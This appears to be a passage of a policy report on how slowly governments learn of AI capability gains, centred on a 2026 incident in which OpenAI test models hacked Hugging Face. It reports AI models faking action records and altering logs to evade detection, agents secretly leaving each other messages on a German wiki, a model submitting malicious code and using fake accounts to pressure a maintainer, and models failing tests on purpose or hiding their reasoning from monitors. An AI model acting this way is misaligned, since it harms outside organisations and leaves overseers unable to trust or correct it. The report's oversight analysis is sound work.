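The recognition time was long even though people inside OpenAI had much of the information. Reuters' sources said several tests ran at once and produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. OpenAI replied that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that models are now so capable in so many ways that one can lose track of any particular ability.

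Better monitoring might have removed most of this delay. OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident.

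The waiting time is zero only because OpenAI chose to announce the incident. If it had said nothing until its next quarterly summary, and reported by calendar quarter, California would have waited at least 72 days, from 20 July to 30 September. Even then, the summary might not have mentioned the incident.

The 36 days of understanding time are a minimum, since officials may not understand an account on the day it appears. They also had to revise their understanding when OpenAI, which had first called the main model "pre-release", explained on 28 July that it was a research prototype the company had never meant to release. Officials who had relied on the first description might have expected to see the model in a pre-launch review.

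Even the August account left gaps. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the models' behaviour. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to judge how well OpenAI had responded. They therefore could not check what OpenAI's staff knew in May, so the 55-day figure rests on the company's own account.

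### Whether the law required a report

IFP claims that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. This is true for New York, whose reporting rules do not take effect until January 2027. It is harder to determine whether the incident fits the definition that both laws share.

Nobody was hurt, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through its conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found it unclear whether the incident met them, because they did not know at the time whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

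Evidence that the models hid their actions came out in August. Casar's letter, drawing on the published investigations, describes models that faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs to avoid detection. This makes deception much easier to establish. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion probably does not apply, because the test measured hacking skill and was not designed to make models deceive their monitors.

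The most doubtful condition is that the incident must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think that an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the definition. But the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks as a route to catastrophe, and these models had carried one out against a real company. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI. A regulator could reasonably have argued that the risk had materially increased.

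California's regulator did not make this argument. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. IFP is therefore right about how California applied the law, but too certain about what the definition covers. Arnold and Llerena point to a deeper fault in the definition: officials may need details of an incident to tell whether a company had to report it.

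A clearer duty to report would not have brought the first news any sooner if the deadlines had run from 20 July. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August and New York's 72-hour deadline on 23 July, both after OpenAI's announcement. A rule covering any serious escape from a developer's controls, harmful or not, could have helped much more. If the findings of 5 July had triggered a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report by 8 July, three days before the break-in.

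### Other incidents and the European inquiries

Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, as Fortune (2026) reported. Meta followed with its own disclosure by 26 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that in its tests, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had twice interacted with real outside accounts and services without permission. Because the institute is a government body and was running the tests itself, it did not depend on a developer to report what had happened.

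OpenAI was slower to disclose another incident involving its models. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes how OpenAI's models spent about two months leaving one another messages on a little-used programming site, where they made more than 15,000 edits. The site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, but OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it in early September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had found out.

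The European Commission may have known about the wiki before the public did. On 7 September it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission's spokesperson would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it before the press reports. In August, JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed EU officials about separate cases of unauthorised hacking.

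Euronews reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, more than four months after their first disclosures. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts such tests outside the Commission's authority.

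### California's allegations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The suit relies on the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances rather than on SB 53. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation.

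The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has ruled on these claims. The opening pages of the complaint do not define a loss of control, so the incidents could range from trivial to serious.

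OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company pointed to its technical report, the outside investigation and its notices to affected organisations, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support the first point, but have no bearing on whether OpenAI answered the subpoenas properly.

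If the allegation about the subpoenas is true, understanding time had already lasted 118 days, counting from OpenAI's announcement, when California sued. The state knew about the incident, knew which company to ask and had the power to demand answers, but it says it did not get them.

### A capability gain without a victim

Hugging Face shortened the delay considerably by noticing the attack, reporting it, making it public and helping OpenAI confirm the connection. The volunteers who moderated the German wiki could delete pages but had no security team to investigate who was writing them, and that episode stayed out of the news for months. Outsiders have even less to notice when a capability gain harms nobody.

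The 46-day total is therefore a poor estimate of how long a quiet gain would stay hidden. A company that tests for a particular ability might recognise it sooner than OpenAI noticed this attack, as happened with Astra in August. But without a break-in, there would be no victim to call the FBI, and a company that preferred silence would have no incident to explain.

The research model's capability gain was revealed by accident. OpenAI began training it and several similar models in May and June, and only a small number of employees used it. The public first heard of it on 21 July, when OpenAI had to explain what had attacked Hugging Face. If the model had stayed inside its test environment, OpenAI would have had no incident to report and no planned release to discuss with federal officials.

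## Trade secrets, confidentiality and employees who speak out

A company can lawfully keep secret most of what it knows about a new model if it has no incident to report and no release to discuss. Some of its employees know the same things, and the law protects a few of them if they tell a government.

### What a developer may keep back

In US law, a trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. A training method or an unreleased model's test scores can qualify if a rival could profit from them. The owner can sue anyone who steals or leaks the secret. But trade secret law does not by itself entitle a company to refuse a regulator's lawful demand, so what officials see depends on what other laws require the company to disclose.

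SB 53 lets a developer redact the safety framework and model reports that it must publish, where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away. It must also keep the full text for five years, but it doesn't have to send that text to the state.

California's Public Records Act lets anyone request state documents, but SB 53 (text reproduced by Counsel Stack) exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from employees. Within the emergency office, only staff with a specific need to know may read the internal-use summaries.

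| Information | What the public sees | What California's officials see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and reports on released models | The published version, perhaps with redactions | The same version |
| Incident reports | At most, anonymised yearly totals | The report |
| Summaries of internal risks | Nothing | The summary |
| Test data on internal models | Nothing | Nothing, unless the developer volunteers it or an investigation obtains it |

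When a developer keeps information from the regulator, the government takes longer to detect a capability gain. California allows a good deal of this secrecy by asking for summaries instead of test data. Keeping information from the public affects the delay only indirectly, by preventing outside experts from pointing out what a summary omits.

The European rules distinguish more clearly between disclosure to officials and disclosure to the public. Companies that signed the EU's code give the AI Office their Model Reports without redactions, unless national security law requires some, and the AI Act obliges officials to protect any trade secrets they receive. The public may get only a summary. The weakness, again, is that a company need not write the report until it places the model on the market.

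### The case for secrecy

Developers have a lot to lose from a leak. Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year on computing power, and one of its researchers finds a way to get the same results with 10% less. The idea would save the company $2 billion a year, and it might fit in a paragraph. A rival that read it would get the same saving without paying for the failed experiments that led to the idea.

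Foreign states may want such ideas too. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, after the company found a hidden recorder in a conference room where executives discussed confidential research and product plans (Compton and Casiano, 2026, *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room*). Prosecutors allege that the engineer had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for the engineer's wife and son (CBS News, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). No court has ruled on the accusations.

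Giving secrets to a government creates another place to steal them from. In early 2024 hackers broke into a system where CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, kept chemical plants' confidential assessments of their own weak points. CISA found no sign that the hackers had taken the files, but it had to warn the companies that they might have been stolen. A state emergency office that held information on every leading developer's best model would be an obvious target.

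The risk of leaks to rivals is a strong argument against giving officials training methods, but a much weaker one against giving them results. If a model's test scores leaked, rivals would gain something from learning that a jump was possible, but they wouldn't learn how to make one. Officials can also check evidence without taking it away. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear inspectors work at the plants and see monitoring data as it comes in.

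The Hugging Face break-in led to several disputes that a company's own summary could not settle. Casar asked OpenAI in August to release its logs and later complained that it had not. On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI, citing new reporting and research that it might have limited the independent audit and that the operation had been broader than it had acknowledged. Neither letter proves that OpenAI hid anything. The company had a fair reason not to publish the logs, because logs of a successful hack could help other hackers, but that hardly justifies withholding them from officials who would keep them confidential.

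### Whom California protects

Employees can tell officials what a summary leaves out. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California gives employees two kinds of protection, depending on what they report.

Any employee may report to any government or law enforcement agency what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, including SB 53. Such violations include failing to report a critical safety incident, breaking the company's safety framework and making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

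If nobody has broken the law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition might cover only a small safety team, or it might include everyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, and a court may have to decide. It does not cover contractors, whom developers often hire to test models, or outside evaluation companies. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed the group and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

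A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee doesn't have to be right, but the danger has to meet the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and few engineers could estimate with any confidence whether it does.

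The employee may take the concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. LawAI doubts that a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The list leaves out the emergency office, even though that office receives the companies' own reports. It also leaves out journalists and the public, even when danger is imminent.

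Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel that covered employees can use if they act in good faith. The company must update the person who raised the concern every month and its board every quarter. The law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify that person. If the company succeeds and retaliates, an employee who acted in good faith but lacked reasonable cause has no claim under SB 53, even though they used the channel properly.

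Suppose an engineer who builds training software sees a model start doing a year's worth of research in a month. The gain breaks no law and the engineer is probably not a covered employee, so SB 53 offers no protection for reporting it. But if the company had promised in its framework to assess every new model before wide internal use and then skipped the assessment, the engineer could safely report that. The protection for most staff is only as broad as the duties the company has accepted.

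New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules. But LawAI notes that the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees, and protects warnings about serious danger even if only one person is at risk.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that this standard is considerably broader than California's and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The bill covers internal and external reports, and bars contracts that force employees to take future disputes to private arbitration.

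In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so this was the proposal's best chance of a vote, but it had not become law by late August. Until it does, employees at private companies have no general federal protection for warning officials about a danger that breaks no law.

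The engineer in the example would have a better claim under the federal text, because it covers dangers to national security and sets no minimum number of casualties. But the danger must still be specific, and "our model has become much better at research" may not be specific enough.

### Contracts and shares

AI companies pay much of their staff's wages in shares, which gives them leverage over employees even after they leave. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million of vested shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted.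 They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a judge to stop it, and the company must then prove it acted for other reasons. But the state's own penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, about 0.5% of what Kokotajlo stood to lose.

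A 2016 federal statute protects people who give a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If a capability gain has broken no law, an engineer who gives officials the model's scores may not be protected. The engineer can reduce that risk by describing the gain in general terms, but officials would then find the claim harder to check.

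### How fast a tip could arrive

An employee could easily inform officials sooner than a scheduled report would. An employee who takes a week to decide and then calls the attorney general would reach officials 7 days after the developer recognises a gain. If the employee first tries the internal channel and waits 30 days for an update before taking a week to decide, officials would hear on day 37. A quarterly summary that takes 20 days to draft would arrive on day 65 on average, 58 days later than the direct call and 28 days later than the slower route. At a progress multiplier of 10, those differences equal 580 and 280 days of ordinary progress.

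Most employees will not call. If $n$ people know of the gain and each has an independent chance $q$ of telling an official, the chance that at least one does is

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If 50 people know and each has a 1% chance (an invented figure), $P$ is about 40%, and direct calls would save an average of 23 days across many such gains. If only five people know, $P$ is about 5% and the average saving falls to three days. The number of people who know matters as much as each person's chance, and companies worried about spies have good reason to keep that number small. Only a few OpenAI employees used the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

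These averages assume that the quarterly summary would mention the gain. If it would not, a call could save far more time.

Employees have sometimes raised warnings early, but with executives rather than officials. Two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter from House Democrats described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, the executives answered that quick testing was necessary to meet the models' release dates. If the employees had told an official instead, a government might have known about the poor monitoring long before the FBI heard of the attack.

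Employees who quit can also get officials' attention. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a report that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a major reason three senators were working on an AI safety bill in September. But a resignation can prompt a new law without officials learning what any particular model can do.

### The dismissals of October 2026

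On 1 October OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI began looking for a leak after a September article revealed that its Astra model used a design that made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company, partly through disappearing messages.

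OpenAI said publicly that the dismissals were for violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details.

The three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Wang was told that the reason for the dismissal was opening an executive's email, and replied that the company had granted that access for recruiting and had not acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term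 interests. In a joint letter, they denied being the source of the Astra article and warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked the company what the three had shared and with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

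The dispute is a poor test of whistleblower law because both sides describe contacts with outside researchers, not with a government. SB 53 does not list outside researchers among the people to whom a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk, so it might not have protected those conversations even if the three are entirely right.

The episode is better evidence about what employees may expect if they speak. Someone thinking of calling an official now knows that OpenAI has asked staff to unlock their phones. Yet employees kept talking to reporters anonymously after earlier disputes, including the dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak in 2024. Senior staff also speak openly about AI risk when their employer agrees with them. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which concerns slowing AI development, lists OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories.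 None of this measures how willing people are to report a secret their employer wants to keep. If the dismissals halved each person's chance of calling, from 1% to 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 50 people would call would fall from about 40% to 22%.

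## Whether officials can understand what they are told

An official who receives a tip or a report still has to work out what it means, decide whether to believe it, and find someone with the power to act. After the Hugging Face break-in, this took at least 36 days.

Suppose a developer writes in its quarterly summary that its models "now complete a wider range of research tasks with less supervision". One of the few officials at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) with a need to know reads it. The sentence could describe a slightly better coding assistant or a model that does a year of research in a month. The official can telephone the company but has no express power to demand the test scores. A tester at UK AISI with access to the model could give it some research problems to see which description fits.

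| Body | What it receives | How it can check | Whom it can tell | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Incident reports and quarterly summaries | By asking the developer | Other agencies, for incident reports; unclear for summaries | Fines for breaking the reporting law |
| New York's office, from January 2027 | The same | By asking the developer | Other agencies | Fines, and new reporting rules |
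| CAISI | Models that companies agree to show | Its own tests | Federal agencies and the White House | Action by other parts of the government |
| EU AI Office | Incident reports, notices and Model Reports | Demands for documents, and tests | Other officials, if they protect trade secrets | Fines and limits on sales |
| UK AISI | Models that companies agree to show | Its own tests | Developers and British security agencies | Advice |

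Only the European office can both demand evidence and act on it. Cal OES mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires, and New York's office belongs to a department that supervises banks and insurers. Both can hire specialists, but they compete for them with the companies they oversee. One person who worked on the Carnegie study by Ziosi and colleagues has since joined Cal OES, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

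### Staff and money

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That implies a UK AISI budget of around $80 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts CAISI's current funding nearer $15 million because it counts a loan from a federal technology fund.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April a new director lasted only days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent agency, NIST, would fill in. By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it still had no permanent director.

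IFP wants CAISI to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. It worked out how many people CAISI would need for the tasks in the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, after talking to evaluation organisations and looking at staffing at UK AISI. It assumed a salary of $195,200 for everyone, which was the top of the highest ordinary federal grade in Washington in 2025. The full cost of an employee is about 1.8 times the salary. IFP then added 10% for other overheads, and on top of that 10% for contracts and 8% for computing power. These assumptions reproduce its total:

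$$184 \times \$195{,}200 \times 1.8 \times 1.1 \times 1.18 \approx \$84 \text{ million}$$

At the same cost per head, $15 million would pay for about 33 people. Even a salary of $195,200 may not attract the best candidates. The shares that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI were worth about ten years of that salary. IFP thinks CAISI would have to use special hiring powers to pay its senior researchers more.

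IFP mainly argues that officials rarely get briefings on frontier AI, and that those they do get tend to be "high-level and sanitized", because the government has too few experts to prepare better ones. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. A larger CAISI would follow developments continuously and could warn such departments earlier. In its August report, IFP called the $84 million a minimum and wrote that responding to automated AI research would probably cost substantially more.

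Two of IFP's assumptions look optimistic. IFP allots only about $5.7 million of the total to computing power, yet Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that soaring computing costs were already straining testers. IFP also expects that most tests could run for many years before they needed major updates, but Mythos had already become too capable for the hacking benchmark Cybench.

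OpenAI has asked for more funding for CAISI, and City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from a free-market think tank, argued that CAISI has the right focus but too little capacity. The proposed amounts are still far below IFP's figure. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, in a budget drawn up before Mythos, and a House bill would provide $20 million a year. FedScoop reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

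### What testers do with early access

UK AISI, which describes itself as the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research, tests models before and after release. Like developers, testers have to try different tools and instructions to see a model's full ability. They also have to read what the model did, which, according to IFP, can mean going through hundreds of pages of written reasoning to check, for example, whether a model failed because the question was faulty.

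Other testers try to bypass models' safeguards. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the safeguards of every system UK AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way. The time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. Developers had not fixed these weaknesses, though they may have known about some of them.

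A test can also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* described a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI helped cause the incident by leaving internet access on, but Anthropic assessed the model's conduct separately and called it a severe form of dishonesty.

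Neither finding shows a government how good a model is at AI research. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Testers can measure parts of it, such as coding, but two competent teams might disagree about whether a takeoff had begun.

Little public evidence shows how long a government test takes. The 30 days of access in the executive order are only a maximum. Officials took twelve days to approve GPT-5.6's broad launch, but they had seen its capabilities before that period began. NIST assessed Anthropic's cryptography results within three days, but that was a narrow question in a field where NIST sets the standards. A model with many new abilities would probably take longer to assess.

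Suppose CAISI's team needs 20 days to test a model, and a new model worth testing arrives every 30 days. The team keeps up. If AI progress doubles in speed and models arrive every 15 days, each one waits five days longer than the one before, and the twelfth waits 55 days for testing to start. At 10 times the original speed, with a model every three days, CAISI would need seven such teams. Companies might instead produce fewer models with larger improvements, which would shorten the queue but leave a larger improvement untested during each delay.

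A queue like this could let developers release models without a compulsory test. In June, OpenAI proposed requiring CAISI to evaluate models before release, but allowing developers to go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

### Reasoning that testers cannot read

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, which helps testers interpret a score. Suppose a model does badly on a hacking test. If it wrote that a high score might lead to restrictions, the testers can tell it failed on purpose. If it can plan to fail without writing anything down, they see only a low score and may report that the model is harmless.

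This method is becoming less reliable. Since May, UK AISI has used its tests of unreleased models to track the properties that let overseers catch a model doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of those properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, also from December, adds that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

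*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, identifies some of the causes. Models that predict text better after pre-training can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some changes to a model's design have the same effect. Training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling its written reasoning, and so can reinforcement learning. The researchers call their two measures imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

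Testers can still watch a model's actions, repeat a test under different conditions or study its internal activity, but all of these take longer than reading an explanation. Studying internal activity also requires much deeper access than sending questions and reading the replies, so a government tester may have to negotiate for it or rely on the developer's analysis.

### Where information gets stuck

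In the United States, information about AI models is split among several agencies. CAISI tests models for the Commerce Department, while the director of the NSA decides which ones count as covered frontier models. In July, *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) described an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. In October, the White House put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the task force had 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, which puts the deadline in February 2027.

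The federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in chemical and biological weapons that developers lack. Khan argues that agencies cannot easily use these to test models because they lack workable arrangements for security clearances and data sharing. A CAISI scientist might therefore find that a model gives detailed advice about a pathogen but be unable to learn from colleagues elsewhere in government how dangerous that advice is.

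Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to ABC News. Critics fear that political staff could tone down findings to please the industry, while others think the change could bring the centre more influence and money. IFP had recommended giving CAISI both a direct line to a senior official and more autonomy, but an informal arrangement may provide the direct line while reducing CAISI's autonomy. CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on models, so outside experts have less chance to spot a mistake before officials act on it.

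State officials have less access to the evidence. The federal test of hacking ability is classified, so a Cal OES official would presumably need a clearance to compare a developer's summary with the results. Federal officials may also have trouble getting the summaries, because it is unclear whether Cal OES can share them. A state official might suspect that a model had improved sharply while a federal tester had the scores to prove it, without either knowing what the other had.

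British officials faced a different barrier, which was getting access to new models. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) notes that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. A senior American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems first. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had dropped the request. The White House and both companies did not immediately comment.

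The request was understandable, since a model that can find flaws in American systems is a risk until those flaws are fixed. But testing in one country after the other delays the second country's results. If each country needs 20 days, the British finish on day 40 instead of day 20. If AI progress is running at 10 times its ordinary pace, the developer makes another 200 days' worth of ordinary progress before the British finish testing. Keeping a model from the British also deprives Washington of a second opinion from UK AISI, which has about eight times CAISI's budget and began joint testing with it in the institutes' early days.

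### Expertise or access

In arguing for a larger CAISI, IFP treats expertise as the main shortage. The queue of untested models supports this view, and so does the vague summary at Cal OES, since an experienced official would at least know which scores to ask for. Access to information is also of little use if nobody can interpret it.

In 2026, lack of access seems to have limited officials at least as much as lack of expertise. UK AISI had money, staff and three years of practice, but it could not test Mythos 5.1 because it did not have access to the model. CISA also lacked access to Mythos Preview in April. Cal OES judged the Hugging Face incident before OpenAI had published its full account, and even a large team of experts would have had to guess what that account would contain.

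Khan says the government lacks model access, testing methods and talent, which seems right. For a capability gain that a company keeps quiet, access matters first, because officials cannot analyse a model they have not seen. Expertise matters more once several companies are showing the government new models every few weeks. Expertise also takes much longer to acquire than access. A government can grant or remove permission to share a model within weeks, as Washington did in the autumn, but CAISI would need to recruit about 150 more people to reach IFP's minimum. If it began recruiting only when a takeoff was under way, most of them would arrive too late to help.

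## How late regulators learned of hazards in other industries

Governments have overseen cars, chemicals and aircraft for much longer than AI, and in each field companies have known of dangers years before officials did. In four well-known cases, official investigations established when people in the company knew and when the regulator found out.

### General Motors' ignition switch

General Motors (GM) fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position when a driver's knee knocked the keys. This stalled the engine and could prevent the airbags from inflating in a crash. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims. The Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges* states that engineers knew the switch turned too easily before production began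 in 2002.

General Motors (GM) hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why its ignition switch recall took so long. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told a Senate committee that a single engineer had approved the switch although it fell far below GM's own specification. Colleagues who looked into the stalling in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that turning the key also disabled the airbags, so they treated the repair as a question of cost. GM turned down a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

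In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number. Investigators then spent years wondering why crash data differed so much between older and newer cars that supposedly had the same switch. In 2013 an expert hired by a plaintiff's lawyer took old and new switches apart and compared them.

GM staff had linked the ignition switch to the airbag failures by the spring of 2012, according to the Justice Department, but GM did not tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) until 7 February 2014, about 20 months later. Manufacturers have five working days to report a safety defect, but NHTSA's *Consent Order* explains that this duty arises when a manufacturer learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that it affects safety. GM's staff put off that decision by keeping their inquiry outside the normal recall process. GM paid the legal maximum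 of $35 million for the late notice and later forfeited $900 million in the criminal case.

NHTSA opened an investigation into the delay 19 days after GM's notice. But it had received complaints about the ignition switch since 2003, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015). In February 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper studying a fatal Cobalt crash found five complaints on NHTSA's website about ignitions switching off. The trooper concluded that the key had probably turned and kept the airbags from deploying. GM sent NHTSA the trooper's report that June. Two NHTSA employees reviewed it, and neither noted the link between the switch and the airbags.

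### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's engineers could not build a diesel car that both met new American limits on nitrogen oxides and attracted enough buyers. According to the facts that Volkswagen agreed with the Justice Department, they wrote software that recognised the standard laboratory test. The car stayed within the limits during the test, but on the road it sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. On 17 May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that an Audi function of this kind was pure cheating and could not be used as it stood. That November a supervisor decided to go ahead with the software and told staff, in effect, not to get caught.

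Before selling a model, Volkswagen had to send the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its test results and describe and justify every device that altered how the emissions controls worked. California's Air Resources Board ran a similar system. Volkswagen lied to both regulators for every model year from 2009 and sold about 590,000 of the affected cars in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

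Researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three vehicles on ordinary roads, and in March 2014 Volkswagen learned that two of them had emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount. California's regulators asked increasingly detailed questions and ran their own tests, while Volkswagen gave false explanations and made useless repairs. Eventually the regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told California that some cars treated their exhaust differently during tests. The EPA issued a public notice of violation 30 days later.

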